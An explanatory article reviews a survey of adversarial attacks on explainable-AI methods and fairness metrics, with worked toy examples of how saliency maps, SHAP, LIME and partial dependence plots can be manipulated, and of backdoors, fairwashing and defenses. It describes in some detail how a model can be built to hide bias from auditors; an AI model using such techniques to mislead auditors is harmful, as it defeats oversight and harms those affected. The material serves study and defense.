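# Baniecki and Biecek's survey "Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence"

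## What the survey covers and how it was made

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence: A survey* is a review article by Hubert Baniecki and Przemyslaw Biecek, two researchers in Warsaw. The journal *Information Fusion* published it in February 2024. It covers a small branch of machine learning research in which some people try to make explanations of a model misleading and others try to prevent this. Baniecki and Biecek call this branch AdvXAI, for adversarial explainable AI.

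Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops explanation methods, which are procedures that take a model and some data and return an account of what drove the model's predictions. A neural network with millions of parameters outputs predictions without readable reasons, so people who need reasons have to extract them afterwards. A bank's auditor may want to know whether a credit model uses the applicant's sex. An engineer may suspect that an image classifier relies on the background instead of the animal, and a chemist may hope to learn from a model which part of a molecule makes it toxic.

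All of these people treat the explanation as evidence about the model. The survey mainly covers the problem that someone can alter this evidence without changing the predictions. A lender with a discriminatory model could give the auditor a chart in which sex appears to have no effect on decisions, and the usual accuracy tests would not reveal the deception, because the model still makes the same decisions.

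### Explanation methods

A toy model is enough to show how the common methods work and why they can disagree. The model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and returns the larger one. For the input (1.00, 0.99), it returns 1.00.

The oldest way to explain such a prediction is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. Here a small increase in x₁ raises the output by the same amount and a small increase in x₂ has no effect, so the gradient is (1, 0). For an image classifier, the same calculation gives one number per pixel, which researchers usually draw as a heat map called a saliency map. The many refinements of this method include integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM. They all need access to the inside of the network.

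A gradient is one kind of feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, compute these numbers using only the model's predictions on altered versions of the input. LIME fits a linear model to the predictions for many altered copies, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation.

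SHAP uses a rule from game theory. Features join one at a time, and those that have not yet joined are set to values from some reference data. Each feature's credit is the average change in the prediction when it joins, over all possible orders. In the toy model, with zeros as the reference, x₁ adds 1.00 if it joins first and 0.01 if it joins second, so it gets 0.505 on average, and x₂ gets 0.495. SHAP therefore splits the credit almost evenly, while the gradient gives all of it to x₁. Neither answer is a mistake, because the gradient measures the effect of tiny changes around the input and SHAP compares the input with a reference.

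The choice of reference matters a great deal. For the same model and input, if the reference is (0, 0.99) instead of (0, 0), x₁ gets 0.01 and x₂ gets 0.

These explanations are local, meaning that each concerns a single prediction. A global explanation summarises the model over a whole dataset. Global feature importance, for example, might be the average size of a feature's local attributions, or the loss in accuracy when an analyst shuffles that feature's column. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction varies with one feature. To draw it, the analyst sets the feature to some value in every row of the data, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. If x₂ is 0 in every row, the toy model's plot for x₁ rises steadily from 0 to 1. If x₂ is 1 in every row, the same model's plot is flat over the same range, and a reader would conclude that x₁ has no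 effect.

### The notation

Researchers had described their attacks in many different vocabularies, and Baniecki and Biecek wanted a single one. They write:

- f for the model, and f(x) for its prediction on an input x
- X for a dataset
- g(f, x) for a local explanation and g(f, X) for a global one
- an arrow, as in x → x′, for a change that an adversary makes
- ≈ for similar results and ≠ for dissimilar ones

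A double arrow (⟹) points from the adversary's change to its effect. The model's parameters appear as a subscript, as in f_θ, when they matter.

The notation makes it easy to see how an attack on an explanation differs from the better-known attack on a prediction. Since the work of Biggio and colleagues in 2013 and Szegedy and colleagues in 2014, "adversarial example" has usually meant an input with a small alteration that makes the model give a wrong answer:

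x → x′ ⟹ f(x) ≠ f(x′)

An adversarial example against an explanation has to satisfy two conditions at once:

x → x′ ⟹ g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′) and f(x) ≈ f(x′)

In the toy model, for example, changing the input from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) leaves the output at 1.00 but flips the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so an explanation that credited only x₁ now credits only x₂. The SHAP values (with zeros as the reference) hardly change, swapping 0.505 and 0.495. Because the same change can affect two explanations so differently, it makes little sense to call an attack successful without naming the explanation method.

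The two partial dependence plots above are a case of X → X′ ⟹ g(f, X) ≠ g(f, X′), where the data changes and the model stays fixed. The same notation covers other attacks: f → f′ means that an adversary retrains or replaces the model, and g → g′ means that they substitute a misleading explanation. g can also be a fairness metric such as statistical parity, which compares how often a model gives favourable predictions to different groups. A fairness metric also summarizes a model over a dataset, so the same formulas apply, which is why a survey about explanations includes attacks on fairness metrics.

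The notation doesn't specify how different two values must be to count as "dissimilar". Read literally, it treats 0.505 and 0.495 as unequal, though nobody would call that a successful attack. Each experiment uses its own distance measure and cut-off, so two attacks under the same formula may differ a lot in strength. The formulas are useful for sorting attacks by what the adversary changes and what stays fixed, but not for ranking them by strength.

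### From reading list to journal article

The survey grew out of a public list of links to papers, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Explainable AI*, which Baniecki (2020) started on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 July 2020. He was still an undergraduate at Warsaw University of Technology, where he received a bachelor's degree in data science in 2021 and a master's in 2022, according to *the team*, the staff page of Biecek's research group. An early copy of the list survives under its original title, *Adversarial Explainable AI*. In it, Baniecki called the list "very much in the making" and invited others to add to it.

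That early list was loosely defined. Under "Attacks on XAI" it included two papers about faking fairness and a study by Tomsett and colleagues that involves no attacker and tests whether the usual scores for saliency maps are statistically reliable. The survey later gave fairness its own section and left out most studies like Tomsett's.

The central idea was in print by February 2021, when Baniecki, in *Adversarial Attacks on Explainable AI*, introduced the subject to a general audience of data scientists. He described an explanation as a function of two variables, the model and the data, so that changing either one can change the result. The article covered one attack of each kind. In the attack through the data, by Dombrowski and colleagues, the adversary looks for an altered image that minimises a sum of two terms:

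distance(new explanation, target explanation) + γ · distance(new prediction, original prediction)

The first term pulls the explanation toward the adversary's target. The second penalises changes in the prediction, and γ sets the weight of that penalty. The two terms correspond to the ≠ and the ≈ in the later notation. In Heo and colleagues' attack through the model, the adversary fine-tunes a neural network to manipulate its explanations while preserving its overall performance, rather than a single prediction. Baniecki reported one defense, by Rieger and Hansen, who average several explanations of the same prediction after rescaling each to sum to one.

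The 2021 article drew on three papers, and the survey expanded this to more than fifty. By then Baniecki was a doctoral student at the University of Warsaw, in the group that Biecek leads. TRR 318, a German research centre that later hosted Baniecki as a visitor, describes his field as efficient methods for explaining machine decisions and the robustness of those methods. *Focus Period halmstad University 2026*, a programme of the Swedish research network ELLIIT, lists Biecek as a full professor at the University of Warsaw and director of the Centre for Credible AI at Warsaw University of Technology. Biecek says in *AI is broken, and we are here to fix it* that the group creates tools and tests new methods, and Baniecki has written explanation software in R and Python. Both researchers build explanation methods, and the survey's research agenda is mostly about repairing such methods.

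Baniecki and Biecek posted the first preprint in June 2023, and Baniecki announced it on the reading list as work in progress. They presented it that year at a workshop on XAI at IJCAI, a general AI conference. For a second workshop, AdvML-Frontiers at the machine learning conference ICML, they wrote *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), which they called a "concise survey" of over 50 papers. They posted an extended preprint in September. The journal version appeared in February 2024 (volume 107, article 102303), and they revised the preprint again in July 2025.

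The argument is almost the same in the early text and the extended one. Both have the same sections in the same order, and the research agenda at the end is nearly word for word the same. Most of the changes expand the coverage or make the text clearer. By the time both texts cite the EU's AI Act near the end, the early one has cited 150 works and the extended one 161. The table of defenses grew from 20 papers to 21, and the extended text cites a 2023 defense by Blesch, Wright and Watson that is not in the early table.

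Baniecki and Biecek also reorganised the fairness section by type of attack and explained some attacks that they had previously only named. They made a more technical correction to the early agenda, where they had called for attacks on explanations of decision-tree ensembles that were "white-box", meaning that the attacker can see inside the model. In the later text, they call instead for attacks on explanation methods that work with any model, by a weaker and probably more realistic adversary who knows only that the model is such an ensemble.

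### Which papers are in it

Baniecki and Biecek started from the 2019 paper *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, which showed that image changes too small to notice could produce a very different explanation without changing the predicted label. Baniecki and Biecek searched the major machine learning venues for related papers from that time on, then followed the citation networks of the papers they found.

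The journal version presents its results in three tables: 25 papers that attack explanations, 21 that defend them, and 8 on fairness metrics. For each attack, Baniecki and Biecek noted whether the adversary changes the data, the model or both, and which datasets, models and explanation methods the experiments used. For each defense, they named up to two attacks that it might address. Readers can find attacks with no listed defense by comparing the two tables, which is how Baniecki and Biecek arrived at their list of open insecurities.

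Some papers in these totals fit their categories only loosely. Ferry and colleagues, one of the eight entries on fairness, use fairness information to reconstruct private data about the people in a dataset rather than attack a fairness metric. Schneider and colleagues, listed among the defenses, ran a user study to see whether people notice manipulated explanations, but propose no algorithm. Two of the 25 attack papers are by the survey's own authors, one on SHAP and one on partial dependence plots. Few other people had attacked global explanations, so leaving these papers out would have been odd, but the authors were surveying an area they had helped to create.

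Baniecki and Biecek deliberately left out the large body of research that evaluates explanations without an adversary. They also excluded from the defense table any method that makes explanations more stable without reference to an attack. Nauta and colleagues, in a 2023 review that Baniecki lists among related surveys, examined more than 300 papers that introduce an explanation method and found that one in three evaluated it only with anecdotal evidence. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some saliency methods produce much the same picture whatever the model has learned. Such explanations can mislead an auditor even without an attack, so a method's absence from the attack table does not show that it is reliable.

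Following citations finds papers by people who knew of one another's work. A paper on the same problem under another name, such as audit fraud or numerical stability, would be hard to find this way if it cited none of the machine learning papers. So would a paper too new to have been cited. The public reading list gave Baniecki and Biecek a second way to find papers, and they thank Xingyu Zhao, Satoshi Hara and Martin Pawelczyk for contributing to it. The survey covers work by Hara and by Pawelczyk, so the list too probably favoured people already in the field.

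The search method matters most for the survey's claims about gaps. Baniecki and Biecek observe that most of the work concerns images and tabular data, with much less on language, graphs or time series, and that 8 of the 11 studies attacking explanations of image classifiers use the same dataset, ImageNet. Researchers may have concentrated on these areas, but a search that follows citations outward from a paper on image classifiers would tend to produce a similar pattern. The survey's tables alone aren't enough to distinguish these two explanations.

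## The attacks, sorted by what the attacker changes

Baniecki and Biecek define ten common types of attack, each by what the attacker changes and what result must differ afterwards. Most of the definitions also require something to stay nearly the same, which helps the attacker avoid notice.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What must differ | What must stay similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | one input | its explanation | its prediction |
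| Data poisoning (e.g. biased sampling) | the data behind the explanation | the global explanation | nothing stated |
| Data poisoning in training | the training data, and so the model | the global explanation | nothing stated |
| Backdoor: fooling | training data, model and input | the explanation | the prediction |
| Backdoor: red herring | training data, model and input | explanation and prediction | nothing stated |
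| Backdoor: full disguise | training data, model and input | the prediction | the explanation |
| Model manipulation | the model's parameters | the explanation of every input | all predictions |
| Adversarial model (against a local explanation) | the whole model | the explanation of at least one input | all predictions |
| Adversarial model (against a fairness metric) | the whole model | the metric | all predictions |
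| Trust manipulation | the explanation | the account people receive | its agreement with the model's predictions |

### Changing the data

An adversarial example changes a single input. In the toy model f = max(x₁, x₂), swapping the two numbers flipped the gradient. Raising x₂ alone, from (1.00, 0.99) to (1.00, 1.01), also flips it and raises the prediction only from 1.00 to 1.01.

The flip is possible because the input lies close to the line x₁ = x₂, where the model switches from one feature to the other. If the attacker can change each number by at most ε, they can flip the gradient whenever the two numbers differ by less than 2ε. With ε = 0.02, they can flip it at (1.00, 0.97) but not at (1.00, 0.50). This attack fails on a linear model because its gradient is the same everywhere.

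Baniecki and Biecek's formula omits the limit ε and requires only that the explanations differ and the predictions match. Read literally, any two inputs that get the same prediction for different reasons would count as an attack. For example, if a classifier labels photographs of two different dogs "dog" with similar confidence, and the dogs stand in different parts of the frame, the saliency maps will differ, as they should. The formula does not state that the input must barely change. Baniecki and Biecek imply this condition with the arrow in x → x′, which they describe as an adversarial change, such as a small perturbation.

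In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou describe an attacker who changes an image to make its explanation as different as possible from the original explanation, provided that no pixel changes by more than ε and the predicted label stays the same. The survey's search began from this paper, which a conference published in 2019.

They tested this on 512 ImageNet images that a small neural network had classified correctly, using three attribution methods: simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. One measure was how many of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 after the change. The attacks reduced this overlap far more than random noise of the same size, and integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods.

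But random noise also changed the maps a lot, leaving an average overlap of less than 30% at ε = 8 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. Ghorbani and colleagues found that noise disturbs the map locally but mostly preserves its overall shape, so the overlap score overstates the visible change. The distance that the map's centre of mass moved matched visible change better, and the attack designed to shift that centre moved it the farthest.

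They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that most affected it. Across 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five after the attack.

They explain the fragility with second derivatives. A small change δ in the input changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of the model's second derivatives. For a linear model, H is zero, so the gradient stays the same. For a single nonlinear unit g(w·x), the worst change of size ε alters every importance score by a proportion that grows with the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector has a fixed Euclidean length and is spread evenly over the inputs, this sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so a unit with 10,000 inputs is ten times as sensitive as one with 100.

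All of this single unit's importance scores grow or shrink by the same factor, so their ranking never changes. Reordering the features requires a model with parts that respond to different inputs, as in the max example.

Each saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at its own input, and the maps differ because the network behaves differently at the two points. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the explanation methods are broken. The two gradients in the toy example are likewise each correct at their own input.

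Data poisoning by biased sampling changes the dataset used to compute a global explanation but not the model. In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) used this attack to change the partial dependence plot for age in a classifier that predicts heart attacks. They altered the columns for resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate, but not age. One altered dataset made the predicted outcome appear to rise with age, and another made it appear to fall.

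They did the same for sex, which the model in their scenario is not supposed to use. One version of the data gave a level plot at about 0.5, which would satisfy an auditor. Another gave a value of about 0.7, which would make the same model look biased.

The formula for this attack doesn't require the altered data to resemble the original. Baniecki and colleagues measured the resemblance with the Jensen-Shannon distance, where 0 means identical distributions, and reported averages over variables of between 0.021 and 0.027. If those averages include the unaltered columns, the two altered columns in the age example moved by roughly six times the average.

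Some models were much easier to exploit than others. The largest distortions of the age plot that the researchers found scored 2 for a linear model, 20 for a random forest, 501 for a neural network and 798 for a deep decision tree. With gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, the score grew from 1 with 10 trees to 321 with 320 trees. With random forests it fell from 62 to 13, so size alone does not determine how easy a model is to exploit.

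The pattern may arise because this attack needs features that interact. If a model computes a·x₁ + b·x₂, new values of x₂ move the plot for x₁ up or down but can't change its slope.

Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that the attack also works only if the auditor never sees the original data. An auditor who draws their own sample would get a different plot.

Poisoning the training data is a different kind of attack, despite the similar name. The altered data produce a different model, and the explanation changes because the model has changed. All three papers that Baniecki and Biecek cite for this type concern fairness metrics. Solans and colleagues, for example, added training points so that the resulting model discriminated against a group. The fairness metric then correctly shows that the model is unfair. An auditor who suspects poisoned training data should therefore worry about the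 model itself. Biased sampling leaves the model unchanged but makes the report about it misleading, so an auditor who suspects that kind of poisoning should look for better data.

### Changing the model

In model manipulation, the attacker changes the model's parameters but keeps its architecture. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) describes a hypothetical developer who finds that an income model relies on race and sex. The developer retrains the model until the explanation gives these features no importance, but doesn't remove the bias.

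Most of their experiments used the image classifiers VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. They continued training each one with an extra loss term that favored misleading saliency maps. "Passive" fooling made the maps uninformative, for instance by always highlighting the edge of the picture. "Active" fooling made them false. For example, in pictures containing both an elephant and a fire engine, the explanation for "elephant" was meant to highlight the fire engine, and vice versa.

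Passive fooling mostly worked. On 10,000 ImageNet images not used for the retraining, the success rate against the targeted explanation method ranged from 27% to 99.9%, and it was above 50% in 17 of 18 combinations of attack, network and method. Active fooling was less reliable. On 200 test images, the success rate was about 95% for VGG19 with one explanation method (a version of layer-wise relevance propagation) but close to zero for DenseNet121 with either method. The researchers chose a separate success threshold for each attack, so these percentages are not comparable between attacks.

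The retrained networks lost between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points of accuracy.

These results do not fully satisfy the survey's formula, which requires a different explanation and a similar prediction for every input. Even the most successful attacks failed on some images. Equal accuracy is also a weaker condition than equal predictions, since two models can both be right 72% of the time but be wrong on different images.

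Heo and colleagues checked whether retraining had changed how one manipulated DenseNet121 reasons, in which case its new explanations could be accurate. They disturbed parts of each image in order of supposed importance and measured how quickly the prediction deteriorated. When they used the original explanation's order, the predictions of the old and new networks deteriorated almost identically. Using the manipulated explanation's order did less damage than using a random order. The retrained network was apparently still using the same parts of the image, although its new explanation highlighted other parts.

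An adversarial model replaces the original completely, so this attack isn't limited to neural networks. The formula also requires the explanation to change for at least one input instead of all of them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited how LIME and SHAP query a model on artificially altered inputs, which often look unlike real data. Their substitute model discriminates on real cases but not on the artificial ones, so the explanations do not reveal the discrimination.

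The toy model shows why this can work. For the input (1.00, 0.99) with zeros as the reference, SHAP uses the model's outputs at (1.00, 0) and (0, 0.99). Suppose that no real input ever contains a zero. A substitute model could return x₂ whenever either value is zero and the larger value otherwise. It would match the original on every real input, but the SHAP value of x₁ would fall from 0.505 to 0.005. Predictions have to stay similar only on the real data, but the explanation also depends on the model's outputs for other inputs.

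### Changing both

In a backdoor attack, the attacker usually poisons the training data so that the model learns a hidden response to a trigger, which is a pattern such as a small sticker in the corner of a photograph. The attacker can later add the trigger to any input. Inputs without the trigger get ordinary predictions and explanations, so routine tests are unlikely to find the backdoor.

Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, introduced the three versions in the table. Suppose that the attacker adds a trigger to a photograph of a dog:

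- In fooling, the prediction remains "dog" and the explanation becomes some pattern that the attacker chose.
- In a red herring attack, the prediction changes to "cat" and the explanation directs attention to a harmless part of the image.
- In full disguise, the prediction changes to "cat" and the explanation stays as it was for the untouched photograph.

For fooling and red herrings, one false explanation can serve for all inputs. Full disguise needs the right explanation for each input separately.

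Which attack works better depends on the application. Noppel and colleagues point out that full disguise would do little to hide malware, because the model would label the program "harmless" but the explanation would still highlight its malicious features. A red herring that highlights harmless features would suit the attacker better.

The ten definitions don't cover every combination. Noppel and colleagues describe an earlier attack, by Xinyang Zhang and colleagues, that alters an input so that its prediction changes but its explanation stays roughly the same. This has the same effect as full disguise but needs no backdoor. It doesn't fit the survey's formula for adversarial examples, which requires the explanation to change and the prediction to stay roughly the same.

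The boundary between backdoors and data poisoning is also unclear. Baniecki and Biecek classify an attack by Zhang, Gao and Su as a backdoor in their table of definitions, but as data poisoning when they discuss attacks that lack a defense.

### Changing the explanation

In trust manipulation, the attacker changes the explanation people are given but not the data or the model. The survey's only example is *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019). *How do I fool you?* uses explanations that are short lists of if-then rules imitating a model. Such a list makes its own predictions, so anyone can measure its fidelity, which is how often those predictions match the model's.

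An explanation with high fidelity can still mislead, as Lakkaraju and Bastani show with a simple example. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal. The model predicts "yes" when x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation is the rule "yes when x₁ ≥ 0". The rule matches the model on every case, so its fidelity is perfect, but if the model shouldn't use x₂, the rule completely hides that it does. Real features are rarely identical, but several together can often stand in for a forbidden one, as a postcode can partly stand in for race.

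Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether this would fool people. They asked 47 law students which features a model for bail decisions should use. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most often wanted prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two. They wrote three explanations of it, with fidelities between 97% and 99%, and showed each of 41 students either the model itself or one explanation. They then asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

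| What the student saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with all four features | 10% |
| An explanation with none of the four | 70% |
| An explanation with only the two desired features | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani summarise this as a 9.8-fold increase in trust. The difference is large, but one student's answer could change the multiple a lot. The 41 students were split into four groups of about ten, and 9.1% is one student in eleven. If one more student had trusted the model itself, the increase would have been about fivefold.

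In a follow-up, six of the recruited students could interactively explore different explanations of the model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of the six trusted the model.

Someone can also mislead people by choosing which explanation to give. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that they would have received the loan if they belonged to that group. It could instead say that they would have received it with double the income, which gives the applicant no reason to complain of discrimination.

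### Fairness metrics

Attacks on fairness metrics fit the same formulas as attacks on explanations and often put the same people at risk. A regulator may look at a fairness score and a feature importance chart in the same audit, and a company with an unfair model has a reason to falsify both.

In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji and colleagues showed that a company could find a readable set of rules that closely imitates an unfair model but looks fairer. Baniecki and Biecek classify this as an adversarial model, but it is close to trust manipulation because the company can keep using the unfair model to make decisions while presenting the rules as an explanation of that model.

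The formula for this attack, unlike the others, has conflicting requirements. It requires similar predictions for every input and a different fairness score, but a score such as statistical parity depends only on the predictions and the groups. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A substitute that makes the same 200 decisions has the same gap. A substitute could close the gap by rejecting ten more men and approving ten more women, but it would agree with the original on only 90% of applicants. "Similar predictions" therefore has to mean agreement on most inputs, and the attacker has to give up some agreement for each gain in apparent fairness. Aïvodji and colleagues measured this trade-off.

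A company can avoid the trade-off by changing the data instead. Fukuchi and colleagues devised a way to select a sample on which an unfair model looks fair, and studied how far they could lower the apparent bias before someone would detect the selection.

### Membership inference

Baniecki and Biecek briefly mention another threat, membership inference, in which an attacker uses explanations to work out whether a person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

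None of the ten definitions fits this threat, because the attacker doesn't alter anything. An explanation may be completely accurate and still do harm by revealing information about the training data, so making explanations harder to manipulate would not necessarily help. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri et al., 2019) therefore describes a possible trade-off between transparency and privacy.

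Later researchers have found more leaks of this kind. According to the literature review in *DeepLeak* (2026), membership inference also works with global explanations, and attackers have inferred people's race and gender from explanations and reconstructed private inputs from Shapley values, which SHAP estimates.

### Where the research is concentrated

Researchers have studied some of the ten types much more than others. Baniecki and Biecek cite nine papers for adversarial examples and only one each for red herrings, full disguise and trust manipulation. Attackers have mostly targeted the oldest and most popular explanation methods, such as SHAP and Grad-CAM. For explanations of reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error, Baniecki and Biecek found a single model-poisoning attack and no direct follow-up.

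The choice of data is also narrow. ImageNet dominates the image studies, and five of the eight papers on fairness use COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in Florida. Seven of the eight use the statistical parity metric. All the attacks on fairness metrics concern differences between groups, and Baniecki and Biecek found none on individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly.

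## The defenses and the attacks they leave open

An explanation depends on both a model and an explanation method, so a defender can try to fix either one. Baniecki and Biecek describe an open debate about which fix works better. The answer depends partly on who the attacker is. If an outsider alters the images sent to a hospital's classifier, the hospital can retrain the classifier to be less sensitive to small alterations. But a lender who builds a deceptive model to get past an auditor has no reason to retrain it, so the auditor can only choose a better explanation method or demand other evidence.

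### Repairing the model

Gradients are fragile where a model curves sharply, as the toy model max(x₁, x₂) does at the line x₁ = x₂. A smooth function can imitate this model without the sudden jump in the gradient:

s(x₁, x₂) = (1/β) ln(e^(βx₁) + e^(βx₂))

The constant β sets how closely s follows the original. Swapping the input (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) has these effects:

| Model | Prediction (before and after) | Gradient before | Gradient after |
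|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| β = 100 | 1.003 | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.269, 0.731) |
| β = 10 | 1.064 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) |
| β = 1 | 1.688 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) |

With β = 10, the explanation hardly changes. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε can change each entry of the gradient by at most 5ε. However, smoothing raises the prediction from 1.00 to 1.064. The error is largest near the line x₁ = x₂, where the original explanation was most fragile, and almost disappears at (1.00, 0.50).

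Dombrowski and colleagues proposed the same repair for neural networks. Many networks use the ReLU function, which has a kink at zero, and softplus is a smooth substitute for it. (The toy model equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and putting softplus in place of ReLU gives exactly s.)

The loss of accuracy can be much greater in a real network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, tested this on ResNet50 with a dataset of ten classes. Swapping in softplus after training cut accuracy from 77% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. The explanation's measured sensitivity to attack fell from 0.61 to 0.00, a perfect score for a network that had become useless. Training with softplus from the start gave 75% accuracy and a sensitivity of 0.10.

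A developer can also keep the network's architecture and penalise curvature during training. The gradients at two points differ by the sum of the second derivatives along the path between them, so the gradients can't differ much if those derivatives stay small along it. According to the survey, Dombrowski and colleagues later added an estimate of the second derivatives' overall size to the training loss.

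Penalties of this kind are slow to compute. In Mehrpanah and colleagues' comparison, training with an explicit penalty on the input gradient took about four times as long as ordinary training, and gave 84% accuracy and a sensitivity of 0.11. Training with a larger learning rate instead gave almost the same results (83% and 0.10) without the extra time.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, penalise unstable explanations directly. For each training image x, their method searches among slightly altered images x′ for the most damaging one, and minimises

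loss(x) + λ · max over x′ of ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁

IG stands for integrated gradients, which here divides the change in loss between x and x′ among the pixels. The bars mean that the method adds up the absolute values of these shares.

The toy model shows why the signs matter. Along the straight line from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), x₁ lowers the output by 0.005 in the first half and x₂ raises it by 0.005 in the second. The shares sum to zero, as they must when the prediction hasn't changed, but their sizes sum to 0.01. Ordinary adversarial training, which trains a model on altered inputs to keep its predictions stable, corresponds to using the plain sum, so it can fail to protect against an attack in which the shares cancel.

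Chen and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets, using Ghorbani and colleagues' attack. On photographs of flowers, the attack left only 8% of an ordinary network's 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. One version of the new method raised this to 66% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 86.8% to 82.4%. Adversarial training alone reached 56%, with 83.8% accuracy, so most of the improvement didn't require a penalty on explanations.

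Training also only partly achieved the formula's objective. On handwritten digits, the penalty term was still 10 to 20 when training stopped, compared with about 1 for the ordinary loss. Chen and colleagues suspect that the second derivatives make training unstable, especially in deep networks.

### Repairing the explanation

Rieger and Hansen's defense averages several explanations without changing the model. It works if the attack changes only one of them. In the toy model, the average of the gradient and the SHAP values is about (0.75, 0.25), and swapping the inputs changes it to (0.25, 0.75). This shift is half as large as for the gradient alone, and adding more methods that the attack doesn't affect would shrink it further.

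An attacker who knows which methods the defender averages can target them all. *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's review of the same field, reports that attacks on one explanation method generally don't carry over to others, but that some do carry over between related methods or when the attacker designs them to. The average is also harder to interpret than its parts, because a gradient and a SHAP value measure different things.

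Other defenses address Slack and colleagues' attack on LIME and SHAP, in which a substitute model gives innocuous predictions on the artificial inputs these methods create. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues changed SHAP to take its reference values from the neighbourhood of the input being explained.

In the toy version of the attack, the substitute model differed from the original only on inputs containing a zero. With a nearby reference such as (0.90, 0.90) instead of (0, 0), SHAP queries (1.00, 0.90) and (0.90, 0.99), where the two models agree, so the attack has no effect. But the explanation now divides between the two features only the 0.10 by which the prediction exceeds that of a similar case, instead of the whole prediction of 1.00.

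Carmichael and Scheirer leave LIME and SHAP unchanged and inspect the artificial inputs that these methods send to the model. Their algorithm compares each input with its nearest neighbours to score how abnormal it is, given the label the model assigns to it. If the scores are distributed very differently from those of real data, the auditor has evidence of an attack and can recompute the explanation without the abnormal inputs. In an example that Baniecki and Biecek reproduce, an attack hides that a model relies on race to predict violent crime rates in American communities. The defense partially uncovers the attack, and race again appears as the most important feature.

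The auditor has to choose how large a difference counts as suspicious, and an attacker might learn to stay below that threshold. Baniecki and Biecek found no research on attacks designed to get around defenses of explanations, although such attacks are common in research on defending predictions.

### Certificates

A defense that stops known attacks may still fail against a better one. A certificate is a proof that no alteration below a stated size can change the explanation by more than a stated amount, so it rules out better attacks within those limits.

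The original toy model has a simple certificate, which is the distance an input can move without changing the gradient. At (1.00, 0.50), the gradient stays (1, 0) for any move shorter than 0.35, the distance to the line x₁ = x₂. At (1.00, 0.99), that distance is only 0.007. Noppel and Wressnegger describe this calculation for ReLU networks, which divide the input space into regions where the gradient is constant. The guarantee covers only the plain gradient, not explanation methods in general.

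*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) produces certificates for any attribution method on images. The method reduces each saliency map to two groups of pixels, for example the top 30% and the rest. It adds random noise to the image 100 times and recomputes the map each time. It certifies a pixel if, with high confidence, the pixel falls into the same group more than 75% of the time, and abstains otherwise.

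The certificate covers every image within a distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.15 × 0.67 ≈ 0.10

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This distance is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, and an attacker spreads the change evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, each value moves by about a fifteenth of one brightness level out of 256. Moving every value by 8 levels, a size that Ghorbani and colleagues used, covers a distance of about 12.

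Anani and colleagues compared 12 explanation methods on five image classifiers, using 100 images. Even at this small radius, they could certify almost none of the pixels in plain-gradient and integrated-gradient explanations computed for the input image. The best methods were layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the prediction changes.

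On one classifier, plain gradients received very many certificates when computed at the network's last spatial layer instead, but the maps were nearly constant grids that located the relevant object no better than chance. A certificate guarantees only that a map is stable, so a map can get one without being useful.

### Which attacks have a defense

In the survey's table of defenses, three of the 21 entries have no linked attack paper, and the other 18 have 26 links between them:

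| Attack paper | Type of attack | Linked defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | adversarial example | 8 |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | adversarial example | 8 |
| Slack and colleagues, on LIME and SHAP | adversarial model | 5 |
| Slack and colleagues, on counterfactuals | model manipulation | 2 |
| Heo and colleagues | model manipulation | 1 |
| Xinyang Zhang and colleagues | adversarial example | 1 |
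| Lakkaraju and Bastani | trust manipulation | 1 |
| The other 18 attack papers | various | 0 |

Only 7 of the 25 attack papers have a linked defense, and three of those 7 account for 21 of the 26 links.

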